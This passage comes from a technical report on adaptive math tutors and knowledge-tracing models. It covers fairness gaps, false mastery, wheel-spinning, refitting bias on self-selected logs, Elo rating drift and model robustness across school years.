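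On Eedi, the measured loss of predictive accuracy was similar. Poorer students' success rate was 8.2 points lower than other students', and a deep knowledge tracing network that was not given the group labels predicted a gap of 4.8 points. Removing the predicted gap raised the mean squared error of the predictions by 0.021 and cut AUC from 0.719 to about 0.64. Erasing the group signal only from the network's internal state reduced accuracy less but left 61% of the gap, because the network also used the skill tested by the next question, and the two groups tended to practise different skills.

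Worse predictions don't always lead to worse teaching. In the researchers' simulated tutor, hiding the gap did not reduce knowledge when the tutor aimed only to raise average knowledge and every model gave the same total amount of help. When the objective also penalized differences between students and a target value, hiding the gap lowered final knowledge by 0.02 to 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers recommend keeping the predictions accurate and putting fairness into the decision rule, with a minimum level of knowledge for every group. A simulated tutor with such minimums narrowed the knowledge gap by 0.10 to 0.18 using 9% to 14% more help. Without them, it narrowed the gap partly by lowering the stronger group's knowledge. Simply giving extra help to the group that was behind worked about as well, or better. No real students took part, so these figures illustrate the argument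 and do not predict results in schools.

The argument is convincing when the gap reflects what students know, but weaker when the gap comes from the questions. If emerging readers understand exponents but get lost in the wording, a model that accurately predicts their wrong answers will keep them practising something they have already learned. Stinar and colleagues suggest tracking reading as a separate skill, so that the tutor doesn't record a reading error as a mathematical one. Giving a sample of students the same exponent problems with very little text would show whether the wording causes the gap. If the gap nearly disappears, designers should rewrite the exercises before changing the model.

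Using group labels in decisions raises its own problems. Eedi has a record of family income for only 29% of students, some labels will be wrong, and the law may restrict their use. Giving each student individual parameters avoids these problems during teaching, but an auditor still needs the labels to find out whether the parameters worked.

Probes can check the mastery labels directly, though they require large samples. In the slow-and-fast simulation, 5.5% of slow learners and 0.3% of fast learners left without the skill. Because of slips and guesses, the two groups would answer 76.7% and 79.8% of probes correctly, a difference of about three points. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 2,700 students in each group, answering one probe each, even if nobody forgot anything. A single school can't run that test skill by skill, so a buyer has to ask the vendor for it.

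## Following a wrong label through the rest of the course

A wrong mastery label affects more than one skill, because the tutor uses it to decide which skills to open next. Suppose a course teaches equivalent fractions, then adding fractions, then equations with fractions, and opens each skill once the student has mastered the one before. A student who passes equivalent fractions by luck is then asked to add 1/3 and 1/4. If the student can't learn to add fractions without the missing skill, every right answer is a guess. With a guess rate of 0.2 and a mastery rule of three right answers in a row, the student has about a 5% chance of passing within ten exercises, and would then start equations with two false labels. The other 95% of such students get stuck. Their logs show trouble with adding fractions, although the skill they lack is equivalent fractions.

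Missed mastery delays the student instead. A student who already knows equivalent fractions has to keep practising them and can't move on to adding fractions. Each delay is usually short, but the extra exercises add up. In Tschiatschek and colleagues' simulation, fast learners did 170 exercises on 20 skills under a shared model, and 120 when the model estimated each student's learning rate. If a term left time for only 120 exercises, these students would finish about 14 of the 20 skills under the shared model.

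### Twenty skills later

In the simulation of slow and fast learners, BKT's false mastery rate per skill was 5.5% for slow learners and 0.3% for fast learners. If errors on different skills are independent, the chance of having at least one unlearned skill after 20 skills is about 68% for a slow learner (1 − 0.945²⁰) and about 6% for a fast learner (1 − 0.997²⁰).

Independence probably understates the harm when skills build on each other. At the opposite extreme, a student who lacks one skill can't learn any that follow:

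| After 20 skills | Slow learners | Fast learners |
|---|---|---|
| Students with at least one unlearned skill | 68% | 6% |
| Average unlearned skills, if errors are independent | 1.1 | 0.06 |
| Average unlearned skills, if each skill requires the one before | 8.4 | 0.6 |

The first row is the same in both cases because it depends only on whether a first gap appears. The cases differ in how much the student loses afterwards. Most real courses fall between these two extremes, because some skills don't depend on earlier ones and a student may repair a gap in adding fractions while solving equations that contain them.

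The 68% could also be too high. If the same few students account for most of the false labels, fewer students have any gap, but those students have more gaps each. An auditor should therefore measure the number of gaps per student as well as the share of students with at least one.

### Errors made before the first lesson

A placement test can create both kinds of error before the student has practised anything. After every question in its initial assessment, ALEKS estimates the probability that the student can answer questions on each topic in the course. As Matayoshi and colleagues explain, students then work only on the topics ALEKS classes as uncertain or unknown. If it wrongly classes a topic as known, the student gets no practice on it.

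One question provides little evidence about whether a student knows a topic. If the student is equally likely to know it or not, and the guess and slip rates are both 0.2, a right answer raises the probability that they know it to 80% and a wrong answer lowers it to 20%. A tutor that relied on that one answer would misjudge one student in five. Prerequisites let an assessment draw on answers to related topics, but they can also spread a mistake. A lucky guess on compound inequalities also counts as evidence that the student knows one-step equations, a prerequisite. Answers from a chatbot can have the same effect in an unsupervised placement test.

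In ALEKS, the lower requirement for uncertain topics limits the harm from missed mastery. The software has less protection against false mastery at placement, because its progress assessments focus on what the student has learned recently and may overlook a topic the student never had to practise.

Young children can find the test itself hard to operate. *Detecting Wheel-spinning and Productive Persistence in Educational Games* (Owen, Roy and colleagues) describes Mastering Math, an app for children from preschool to second grade. Each skill has a pretest, and failing it opens a game that teaches the skill. Children answer partly by dragging objects across the screen, and the app records how often they miss the target. A child who can count but can't drag accurately might fail the pretest and have to practise counting.

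A student can also end up in the wrong course. Israni, Sales and Pane (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, analyzed the logs of 18 high schools in a randomized trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a forerunner of MATHia. Students mastered 92% of the sections they worked on in Bridge to Algebra, a remedial course, compared with 83% in Algebra I and 75% in more advanced courses. The high rate in the remedial course could mean that it suited its students or that many already knew the material. Mastery rates alone don't show which, so a school should give students in an easier course some questions from the next one to answer without help.

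### What a weak skill does to the next lesson

Most tutors hold weak students back, which makes it hard to see how they do when they move on. *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* avoids this problem by studying Rori, a WhatsApp tutor with no mastery rule, used by students in seven African countries. Zhang and colleagues fitted BKT to the answers of 543 students and compared the mastery estimate at the end of each lesson with the student's accuracy in the next lesson on the same topic and at the same grade level.

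Accuracy in the next lesson was 0.53 after mastery estimates below 0.3 and 0.83 after estimates of 0.98 or more. The researchers then used a multilevel model to account for differences in students' overall performance and in lesson difficulty. The gap fell from 0.30 to 0.072, which is less than one question in a ten-question lesson. About three quarters of the original gap therefore reflects who the students were and which lessons they took.

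The remaining 0.07 doesn't measure the harm either. It could be too high, because tiredness or a friend's help one afternoon may affect a student's results in two lessons. It could also be too low, because if old gaps make a student do badly everywhere, the model counts part of their harm as a general trait of the student. Lessons on the same topic don't always depend on each other, and the effect may be larger than average where they do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment could establish the cause.

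### Wheel-spinning

Students who lack a skill's prerequisites may practise it for a long time without mastering it, which researchers call wheel-spinning. Beck and Gong introduced the term in 2013 for students who do ten exercises on a skill without getting three right in a row, which counted as mastery. They found wheel-spinning in 31% of student-skill pairs in Cognitive Tutor and 38% in ASSISTments, as Wan and Beck recount in *Considering the influence of prerequisite performance on wheel spinning*.

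Later figures vary widely. Wan and Beck found a wheel-spinning rate of about 20% in a year of ASSISTments data, even though they included students who stopped early without mastering the skill. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Early detection of wheel spinning*, found rates of 6.6% and 0.56% in two algebra sections of MATHia and 10.2% in a geometry tutor. When they instead counted a student as wheel-spinning if BKT's predictions settled before performance neared its maximum, the rates rose to 24.2%, 2.2% and 13.2%. Of the cases that met either definition, only 14% to 42% met both.

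A vendor's wheel-spinning rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the vendor defines wheel-spinning, and even a clear definition will misclassify some students. For example, if wheel-spinning means not getting three questions right in a row within ten exercises, a student who knows the skill but slips on 20% of questions has about a 4% chance of being wrongly labelled.

Wan and Beck found that students with weak prerequisite skills were more likely to wheel-spin, but that two skills chosen at random for each student predicted wheel-spinning about as well as the prerequisites did. They combined the ASSISTments data with an expert's map of prerequisites and looked at students who had practised at least one prerequisite of the skill they were learning. Those with the weakest prerequisites were wheel-spinning in 50% of cases, compared with 10% for those with the strongest. Adding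 prerequisites to their wheel-spinning detector raised its AUC from 0.884 to 0.888, while adding the random skills instead raised it to 0.887.

This agrees with the Rori result, where most of the apparent effect of one weak skill also came from general differences between students. A weak prerequisite may still have an effect of its own. Among students with low scores, weak prerequisites were associated with more wheel-spinning than equally weak skills chosen at random. Students who wheel-spun at least once did so on only about 23% of their skills, so they were not weak at everything. The expert's map may have contained wrong links, which would hide part of the effect.

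Getting stuck can also make the evidence the tutor collects next less reliable. Rodrigo and Beck (2014), in *Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors*, studied 116 students in the Philippines. Their analysis suggests that confusion leads to wheel-spinning and that wheel-spinning leads students to game the system, while boredom plays no causal role. The researchers inferred these causes from observations, so their conclusions depend on assumptions. If they are right, one false label can lead to another, because a stuck student can start guessing or clicking through hints and eventually pass. A student who only guesses, with a guess rate of 0.2 and no limit on practice, needs 155 exercises on average to get three right in a row.

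Developers can detect many cases of wheel-spinning before the tenth exercise. After four steps, the best detector that Zhang, Huang and colleagues built had a precision of 77% (the share of flagged cases that did turn into wheel-spinning) and a recall of 64% (the share of wheel-spinning cases that it flagged) under the first definition. Under the second definition, precision was 91% and recall was 81%. A much simpler detector that used only the percentage of right answers came close, with 94% precision and 77% recall.

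The detectors would probably do worse in live use, because the researchers left out cases with too few answers to classify, and a working tutor can't know in advance which students will stop early. Under the first definition, almost all the detectors had precision and recall below 20% during the first three steps, and all of them missed most cases in the MATHia section where wheel-spinning was rarest. Prerequisites could help early on, since in the ASSISTments data they were most useful for prediction at the first exercise and added nothing reliable by the eighth.

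Slow progress alone is a poor sign of wheel-spinning. Owen and colleagues had people review the records of children in the slower half of Mastering Math users after 12 weeks. The reviewers judged that 79 were persisting productively and 39 were wheel-spinning, and they had too little information to judge another 14. The researchers then built a detector that predicts these judgements from week 4 data, which would leave teachers eight weeks to step in.

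### Moving on without mastery

Tutors and teachers also let students go on when they know that the student hasn't mastered a skill. Israni and colleagues counted how each section ended in the two years of the Cognitive Tutor trial:

| How the section ended | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The student mastered it | 84.7% | 80.8% |
| The problems ran out and the software moved the student on | 13.1% | 14.7% |
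| The teacher moved the student on | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| The student stopped using the tutor | 1.3% | 2.4% |

The software moved students on without mastery 16 times as often as teachers did in the first year and seven times as often in the second. The median student worked on 43 sections in the first year, so at the average rate the software would have moved that student on from five or six of them without mastery.

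Teachers seldom based these overrides on the individual student. Differences between students accounted for 3% of the variation in overrides in the first year and 1% in the second, while differences between schools accounted for 30% and 43%. Some teachers helped students catch up with their classmates, and others moved a whole class on the same day, perhaps to cover a topic before an exam. Only 2% of overrides in the first year and 8% in the second sent a student back to an earlier unit.

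Students whom a teacher had moved on at least once scored about 0.15 standard deviations lower on the final algebra test than similar classmates, a gap roughly three quarters the size of the tutor's overall benefit in the trial. In a simple plot, students with more overrides tended to improve more. The negative result appeared when the researchers compared students within the same classroom, and it remained when they also adjusted for pretest scores and background. An unmeasured difference between students as important as the pretest score could explain most of it. The estimated effect also varied between classrooms and was positive in some, which would be expected if some teachers were moving on students whose mastery the tutor had missed.

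Other findings from the trial also suggest that an unmastered section is not always a loss. In high schools, the tutor clearly helped only in the second year, when students departed from the standard course more often. Israni and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis by Sales and Pane, which suggested that students who were more likely to master sections may have gained less from the tutor. A school can learn more from its own overrides if teachers record a reason for each one and the tutor tests the student on the skipped skill a few weeks later.

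### Stopping an error from spreading

Scheduled review can find false mastery before it causes visible trouble, and it gives the student useful practice. But a wrong answer in a review can also be a slip. With guess and slip rates of 0.2, and ignoring forgetting, the chance that a student lacks a skill after the tutor has declared mastery is:

| Review answers | Slow learner | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|
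| None yet | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| One wrong | 19% | 1.2% |
| Two wrong | 48% | 4.6% |
| Three wrong | 79% | 16% |

If the tutor reopened a skill after one wrong answer, the mastery label it removed would usually have been correct. Requiring two wrong answers would find 64% of the gaps and wrongly reopen 4% of the skills that students had learned. That seems worthwhile for a skill that many later units depend on. A student who has forgotten the skill needs the practice too, even if the original label was correct.

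A tutor can also wait until a student fails a later skill, then check its prerequisites. Suppose 95% of slow learners who lack a prerequisite get stuck on the next skill, as do 20% of those who have it. Getting stuck raises the chance of a missing prerequisite from 5.5% to 22%, and two wrong answers on the prerequisite then raise it to 82%. This method needs fewer questions than reviewing everything, but the student has to struggle first.

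The tutor should test the prerequisites before reopening any of them. In the ASSISTments map, skills with prerequisites had 2.4 on average and up to eight, so the tutor may have several to choose from. Wan and Beck's comparison with random skills shows that a weak prerequisite can simply be a sign that a student is struggling in general. The tutor may also have no record of how the student did on the prerequisites, because teachers often hadn't assigned them in ASSISTments.

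A limit on practice frees students who are stuck, but the tutor's next step matters as much as the limit. ALEKS ends an attempt after five wrong answers in a row, suggests another topic and doesn't count the first as mastered. With a slip rate of 0.2, a student who knows the skill has only a 0.03% chance of missing five particular questions in a row. Cognitive Tutor went on to the next section, even if that section depended on the missing skill. A tutor with such a limit needs to keep the skill marked as unmastered and offer a different explanation, an easier prerequisite or a teacher's help.

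Setting the limit too low would cut off students who are about to succeed. Palaoag, Rodrigo and colleagues (2016), in *Wheel-spinning in a game-based learning environment for physics*, found that about 30% to 40% of students who tried a level eight or more times never completed it. The rest completed it, so a limit of eight attempts would have stopped more successes than failures.

The tutor can also pass uncertain cases to a teacher. In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this called selective prediction, in which a model makes no prediction when it is too uncertain. They ran each prediction 100 times, switching off a random part of the neural network each time, and treated a wide spread of results as a sign of uncertainty. This method works with existing models without retraining them. Three of the four researchers work for Eedi, whose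 data they used.

The three tested models predicted about 72% of answers correctly. Setting aside the most uncertain 20% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points. The error rate was 1.45 to 1.60 times as high among the predictions set aside as among those kept. A teacher who reviewed that fifth of the cases would therefore see only about 27% to 29% of the errors, compared with 20% if the tutor chose cases at random.

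The teacher would also have a heavy workload, with 600 cases to review in a class of 30 students who each answer 100 questions. Mitton and colleagues suggest that an uncertain prediction could instead trigger an easier diagnostic question or a short mastery quiz. This seems more practical, because the teacher could then review only the students whose results remained unclear.

The models set aside only 16% to 17% of predictions for the weakest quarter of students, less than for any other quarter. The researchers consider this fair because the method doesn't send weak students to teachers by default. But a model can confidently and wrongly predict that a student will fail, and a teacher would not see those cases. The study measured predictions of the next answer rather than mastery labels, and did not test the method in a classroom. A developer could first apply the method to decisions about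 when a student moves on from a skill that many later units require, since a few minutes of a teacher's time could prevent the most trouble there.

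## Refitting the tutor on data it selected itself

A tutor's mistakes can also affect students who haven't started the course yet, because developers periodically refit its model on the answers it has collected. The current model decides when a student stops practising a skill or which question comes next, so the logs contain answers only to questions it chose. Developers then fit a new model to those logs and usually test it on another part of the same logs. If it scores well, they install it, and it chooses questions for the next students.

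Pelánek, Řihák and Papoušek (2016), in *Impact of Data Collection on Interpretation and Evaluation of Student Models*, contrast adaptive tutoring with weather forecasting. A bad forecast doesn't change the weather, so the next day's measurements reveal the error, but a tutor with a bad model may never collect the answers that would show it is wrong.

### How stopping at mastery flattens the learning curve

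Developers often check a set of exercises by plotting a learning curve, which shows students' average accuracy at the first attempt, the second and so on. A mastery rule distorts the curve because the strongest students leave first.

Suppose 50 strong students improve from 90% accuracy on the first exercise to 95% on the sixth, and 50 weaker students improve from 30% to 50%. If all 100 did six exercises, average accuracy would rise from 60% to 72.5%. But if students leave after three right answers in a row, about 45 of the strong students and 6 of the weaker ones will have left before the sixth exercise. The 49 who remain average about 55%, so measured accuracy falls even though every student improved. A designer who read that drop as a failure to learn might rewrite exercises that were working.

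Pelánek and colleagues found a milder version of this when they simulated students who improved gradually. The curve was much flatter and noisier with a three-in-a-row rule than when every student did every exercise.

The distortion can be reversed when students choose when to stop. If the more successful students keep going longer, average accuracy rises with each attempt even if nobody learns anything. The same selection effect can raise later success under a stricter threshold. Some apps have both problems.

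### One refit, worked through

Stopping can also be followed by badly wrong parameters. Pelánek and colleagues generated answers from BKT with known parameters and then fitted BKT to them, so the model matched the simulated students exactly. The fit was good when every student gave 20 answers and poor when students stopped after three right answers in a row:

| Parameter | True value | Fitted, 20 answers each | Fitted, stopped at three in a row |
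|---|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Learning | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Slip | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Guess | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The paper doesn't follow these parameters into a tutor. The next table does, using the BKT formulas to calculate what a tutor would estimate from the same answers under the true and refitted values:

| Student's answers | Estimate, true parameters | Estimate, refitted parameters |
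|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Wrong | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Right | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Right, right | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Right, wrong, right | 0.51 | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the refitted tutor would let a student leave after two right answers, whereas a tutor using the true parameters would require four. Of the students who left this way, 21% would not know the skill, although the tutor's estimate implies only 2%. No matter how many wrong answers a student gave in a row, the estimate would never fall below 0.59, and two right answers would then be enough to pass.

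In this example, Pelánek and colleagues refitted the model only once. The refitted tutor would stop students even sooner, so the next set of logs would be shorter still, but the example doesn't show that errors grow with every refit.

The stopping rule may not be the only cause. Every student answers at least three questions before the rule can apply, so it can't affect the first three answers. Under the true parameters, 21% of students get all three right, but the refitted parameters predict only 8%. In theory, a stopping rule that depends only on recorded answers doesn't bias a maximum-likelihood fit, provided the model is correct and there are enough data. The fitting procedure probably contributed to the error, perhaps by stopping at a poor solution. Comparing predicted and actual results on the first three answers takes a few minutes and would have revealed the error. Checking the slip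 rate would have revealed it too, since 0.52 means that students who know the skill answer incorrectly more than half the time.

Real students never match a model exactly, so the fitted slip rate depends on how many answers each student gives, as it did in the earlier simulation of half-learned skills. This happens even without a mastery rule. If a refit makes the tutor stop students sooner, the next refit may therefore produce different parameters even if the students are no different.

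### Mistakes that the logs can't reveal

A false prerequisite can survive any number of refits. Suppose a language course requires students to master colors before it teaches words for clothes. Students who learned the clothing words without knowing the colors would show that the rule is wrong. But the tutor never teaches clothing words to students who haven't mastered colors, so its logs contain no such cases, and collecting more data under the same rule would not add any.

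Wrongly defined skills are also hard to detect. If a course has ten skills and a faulty model merges two of them, its predictions for the other eight don't change, so its overall accuracy will look almost as good as the correct model's, even though some students will miss practice on one of the merged skills. In *Exploring the Role of Small Differences in Predictive Accuracy using Simulated Data*, Nižnan, Papoušek and Pelánek (2015) found that the feedback loop can hide this small difference in accuracy. They simulated 5,000 students and 200 questions on two skills, and gave one model the wrong skill for 50 of the questions. That model predicted answers about as well as the correct version when it chose the questions itself, but less well on data collected with other models.

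A fixed order of exercises creates another blind spot. Suppose a student's ability rises by Δ with each exercise and the difficulty rises by Δ′. At the k-th exercise, the chance of a right answer is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₀ − d₀ + k(Δ − Δ′)))

where θ₀ and d₀ are the starting ability and difficulty. Only the difference between Δ and Δ′ affects the answers. If both are 0, the student learns nothing from equally hard exercises. If both are 0.5, the student learns a lot from exercises that get harder just as fast. The logs look the same in both cases, so no refit can separate them unless some students do the exercises in a different order.

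### Tests that favor the wrong model

Developers sometimes fit a model to the earlier part of each student's record and test it on the last 20%. If a mastery rule ends practice after a run of right answers, those records tend to end in right answers. Pelánek and colleagues imagine students who answer at random, with one model correctly predicting a 50% chance of success and another predicting 70%. If students leave after three right answers in a row, the correct model has a squared error of 0.25 on each of the final three answers and the other has 0.09, so the wrong model scores better.

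The stopping rule can also change which model predicts better. In another of their simulations, performance factors analysis predicted better than BKT when every student gave the same number of answers, but worse when students stopped at mastery.

The clearest evidence from real students comes from a Czech geography app that asked multiple-choice questions, such as the name of a highlighted country. The developers randomly assigned users to one of four versions. Each version chose the country either adaptively or at random, and the wrong options either adaptively or at random. With adaptive wrong options, a question about Rwanda might offer Burundi and Tanzania, which students easily confuse with it. The developers collected between 200,000 and 250,000 answers from each version.

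Pelánek and colleagues then tested four simple models on each set of answers. The more adaptive the version, the larger the prediction errors and the smaller the differences between models. Whether the student's average or the question's average predicted better depended on which version had collected the data. The estimated difficulty of European countries also depended much more on the version than on which of two estimation methods was used.

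This happens because a good adaptive tutor chooses questions that are neither too easy nor too hard, and the answers to those questions are the hardest to predict. In the simulation by Nižnan and colleagues, a model that made the same prediction for every answer looked competitive when a perfect model chose the questions. But it would have given students very different questions. Out of 50 questions, the constant model chose an average of 12.5 that the perfect model would also have chosen, which is no better than chance, while a model that tracked the two skills correctly chose 30.4. So if several models predict adaptive logs equally well, a developer shouldn't conclude that they would teach equally well.

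Knowledge-tracing models can also score well on logged answers while capturing little about the individual student. *Do We Fully Understand Students' Knowledge States?* (2023) found that these models tend to memorize whether students usually get a particular question right, which helps them predict the next answer.

### Difficulty ratings that spread apart

Many adaptive tutors don't wait for a refit and update question difficulties after every answer. A common method is the Elo system, which comes from chess and treats each answer as a match between a student and a question. If E is the predicted chance of a right answer and X is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the updates are

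student's rating: new = old + K(X − E)

question's difficulty: new = old − K(X − E)

where K sets the size of each step. Bolsinova, Gergely and Brinkhuis (2025), in *Keeping Elo alive*, simulated 1,000 students answering 1,000 questions each from a pool of 200, with abilities and difficulties that never changed. The ratings settled down when the system chose questions at random or kept the difficulties fixed. When it chose questions from the current ratings and updated the difficulties as well, the ratings kept moving further apart.

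This happens because the system chooses questions partly based on errors in their difficulty ratings. Strong students get questions with high difficulty ratings, some of which are too high by chance. The students do better on these overrated questions than the system predicts, so their own ratings rise too far. Hard questions also go more often to students whose ratings are too high. Those students do worse than predicted, which pushes the difficulty ratings up further. The reverse happens with weak students and easy questions.

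The effect seems to be small in practice. In *Tracking with (Un)Certainty*, Hofman, Brinkhuis and colleagues (2020) found that the difficulty ratings in a subtraction game on Math Garden, a Dutch mathematics platform, spread further apart between 2013 and 2017. Bolsinova and colleagues estimated that the spread of students' ratings grew by only about 3% in four years, probably because real systems adjust a question's rating in smaller steps as it collects more answers. The effect also preserves the ranking of students and questions, so the tutor can still choose suitable questions. But *Tracking a multitude of abilities as they develop* (2022) points out that predicted success rates above 50% become too high. A tutor that compares these predictions with a fixed mastery threshold would gradually become more lenient.

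One remedy is to hold the difficulty scale fixed. *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system* (2025) reports that this solved the problem in Prowise Learn, a working platform. Bolsinova and colleagues propose keeping two ratings for every student and question, and using one to choose the question while updating the other. Their ratings then settled, but took about five times as long to do so as ordinary Elo ratings with random questions.

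Mixing in random questions also helps. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A multidimensional Elo method for online item calibration*, simulated a new pool of 180 questions with a fixed budget of 36,000 answers. For questions that each tested one skill, the typical error in difficulty was:

| Share of questions chosen adaptively | Typical error in difficulty | Questions with fewer than 100 answers |
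|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0% |
| Two thirds | 0.22 to 0.26 | 2% to 3% |
| All | 0.42 to 0.56 | 12% to 16% |

True difficulties had a standard deviation of 1, so an error of 0.5 is large. Choosing a third of the questions at random removed most of the extra error. When the pool included questions that tested two skills at once, mixing random and adaptive selection worked slightly better than random selection alone. However, the random questions always came first, so the tutor had a reasonable estimate of each student's ability before it started to adapt. Random questions scattered through a course may not work as well. The simulated students also didn't learn during the test.

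### Correcting for the answers that are missing

A developer can also leave the tutor unchanged and correct the logs. The basic method weights each answer by 1 divided by the probability that the tutor would ask that student that question. Suppose 100 strong students would answer a question correctly 90% of the time and 100 weak students 40% of the time, so the true average is 65%. If the tutor asks 80 of the strong students and 20 of the weak ones, the logs show 80 right answers out of 100. Counting each strong student's answer 1.25 times and each weak student's answer five times brings the average back to 65%.

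Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Smoothness Doubly Robust Learning for Debiased Knowledge Tracing*, combine these weights with a second model, which predicts how large the knowledge-tracing model's error would have been on each unasked question. They estimate the overall error as the average, across all possible questions, of

ê + (o / p̂)(e − ê)

Here ê is the predicted error, e the actual error, p̂ the estimated probability that the question was asked, and o is 1 if it was asked and 0 if not. The result is unbiased if either the probabilities or the predicted errors are accurate, which is why statisticians call the method "doubly robust".

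The researchers applied it to six neural models on nine public data sets. AUC improved in 52 of the 54 combinations, but by less than 2% in most of them. The largest gain was from 0.735 to 0.772. Part of the gain may be unrelated to selection bias, because the method also improved predictions on simulated data that had none. The tests on real data used logged answers, so they don't show whether predictions improved for questions the tutor didn't select.

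Zhan and colleagues also had to estimate the selection probabilities, because public data sets rarely include them. A developer can avoid this by having the tutor record, with every question, the probability of choosing it and the version of the model that chose it. This takes little storage, but the probabilities are useful only if the tutor sometimes chooses at random. If it always follows a fixed rule, every probability is 0 or 1, and weighting can't make up for answers to questions that had no chance of being asked. Very small probabilities can also distort the result, because the answer to a question with a 1% chance of selection counts 100 times, even if it was a slip.

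### Random questions and random extra practice

Pelánek and colleagues recommend choosing some questions at random from a reasonable set, and they expect this to have little effect on students' experience. The developer then fits or tests the model on answers to these questions, which the tutor did not choose using its estimates. ALEKS's randomly chosen extra problem, described earlier, can serve this purpose.

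The right share of random questions depends on the size of the course. Suppose 2,000 students answer 500 questions each and the course has 400 skills. If 2% of questions are random, each student gets ten of them, which yields about 50 random answers per skill. With a true success rate of 60%, the margin of error for one skill is about 14 percentage points. Raising the share to 10% cuts it to about 6 points, but each student then spends 50 questions on material that may be too easy or too hard. A small course would do better to combine several terms of data or to limit random questions to the skills that many later units require.

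To test whether students need to master colors before studying clothes, the tutor has to open the clothes unit early for a few dozen randomly chosen students who haven't mastered colors, then compare their progress with that of students who have. A single question about clothes isn't enough, because students who haven't studied the unit will fail it whether or not they know the colors. If the prerequisite is real, the students who start early will struggle, so the trial needs a low limit on the number of exercises.

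To collect the missing answers after mastery, the tutor has to extend practice for some students at random. For example, it could give three more exercises to a randomly chosen 10% of students who reach mastery, which adds an average of 0.3 exercises per mastered skill. In the learning-curve example, about five of the 51 students who left early would continue to the sixth exercise, and counting each of them ten times would, on average, restore the true accuracy of 72.5%. A real course would need many more students for a stable result.

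The extra exercises can also reveal false mastery. With guess and slip rates of 0.2, and ignoring any further learning, a student who lacks the skill has a 90% chance of getting at least two of the three wrong, compared with 10% for a student who knows it.

Random questions improve the data, but they may do little for students whom the tutor already misjudges. In *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 students, a fifth of whom wrote in non-standard English and had 5% of their right answers marked wrong. The 5% came from a small test in which one of three language models rejected two of 40 correct answers after accepting the same content in standard English. The tutor underestimated these students and gave them easier questions, from which they learned less. After 100 questions, their ability was 0.884 on a scale from 0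 to 1, compared with 0.922 for everyone else.

Choosing 10% of questions at random only reduced the gap from 0.038 to 0.035. The same faulty marking applied to the random questions, so the tutor kept receiving wrong evidence. The researchers reduced the gap to 0.003 with targeted questions. When a student's estimate stayed well below those of classmates, the tutor asked a slightly harder question and, if the student got it right, raised the estimate to that question's level.

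This result may not carry over to other tutors. In the simulation, a student whose ability was 0.3 below the level of the harder question still had a 45% chance of getting it right, so a right answer was weak evidence. The method may have worked largely because it raised estimates in a tutor that underestimated everyone. In a tutor prone to false mastery, the same rule could make the errors worse. The simulation kept its neural model fixed, so it shows a loop between students and tutor but doesn't test repeated refitting.

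### Checking a refit before it goes live

Simulated students let a developer run the whole loop before any real student meets the new model:

1. Generate students whose knowledge is known at every exercise. Include some who learn suddenly, as BKT assumes, some who improve gradually, and some who start with different amounts of knowledge.
2. Run them through the current tutor with its real mastery rule and question selection, and keep only the answers that it would log.
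3. Refit the model on those logs with the same software and settings used for real data. If the students came from BKT, check whether the fit recovers their parameters.
4. Run new simulated students through the refitted tutor and count false mastery and unneeded exercises. Then refit it again on the new logs, several times, to see whether the errors settle or grow.

The refit that produced a slip rate of 0.52 would fail at the third step. The fourth step matters most when the model is too simple to describe the students, because its parameters can then keep changing as the tutor stops students earlier or later.

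These checks take some programming and computing time but no student time. They can only catch problems that the developer thought to simulate. If real students guess rapidly or copy answers from a chatbot and the simulated ones don't, a faulty refit can still pass. A developer can limit the damage by giving the new model to a small random group first and keeping the old one for everyone else. The developer should log both models' predictions for every student, whichever model chooses the questions. Nižnan and colleagues' simulation shows that a model can look as good as its rival on data gathered while it chose the questions, but worse on data gathered while another model chose them.

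## Catching drift while the course is running

A model that passes every check before release can still lose accuracy because students, exercises and schools keep changing. Covariate shift is a change in who uses the tutor, such as an influx of beginners. It does limited harm if the model still interprets each student's answers correctly. Concept drift is more serious because the same answers come to mean something different, as when students start copying them from a chatbot.

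When accuracy falls, the developer has to find the cause before choosing a repair:

| Cause | Example | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| New cohort | A district with weaker preparation joins | New starting estimates |
| Changed content or interface | Designers reword the exponent problems | New guess and slip rates for those skills |
| Seasonal use | Summer users repeat a failed course | Often none; compare with the same weeks last year |
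| Forgetting | Students return after a long holiday | Scheduled review |
| New outside help | Students start copying answers from a chatbot | Different evidence, such as supervised questions |
| Model update | A refit lets students leave skills too soon | A return to the previous version |

Seasonal changes can look like drift and then disappear. *Knowledge Tracing Over Time*, a study of ASSISTments by Lee, Croteau and colleagues, left out summer data for this reason. In some summers most users were catching up on missing credits, and in others most were strong students doing extra work.

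Basic BKT ignores forgetting, so a mastery label can become wrong even if the tutor and its users stay the same. When Lee and colleagues added a forgetting rate, AUC rose in every comparison, by 0.004 to 0.042. But BKT normally applies this rate once per exercise, however many days have passed, so it can't show which labels went out of date over a holiday.

### Five school years of data

In *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly different models lose accuracy. They drew ten samples of 50,000 assignments from each school year between 2019–20 and 2023–24 on one online learning platform. They trained each model on one sample, then tested it on the other nine from that year and on samples from every later year. They kept the samples equal in size to make the comparison fair, since the busiest year had over 21 times as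 many answers as the quietest. They also dropped rarely assigned problem sets so that unfamiliar exercises would account for less of any decline.

The table shows the straight lines they fitted to the results:

| Model | Adjustable parameters | AUC in the training year | Change in AUC per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BKT with forgetting | 2,012 | 0.84 | −0.010 |
| Performance factors analysis | 1,208 | 0.73 | −0.015 |
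| Deep knowledge tracing | 734,026 | 0.74 | −0.020 |
| SAKT, using skills | 262,982 | 0.88 | −0.028 |
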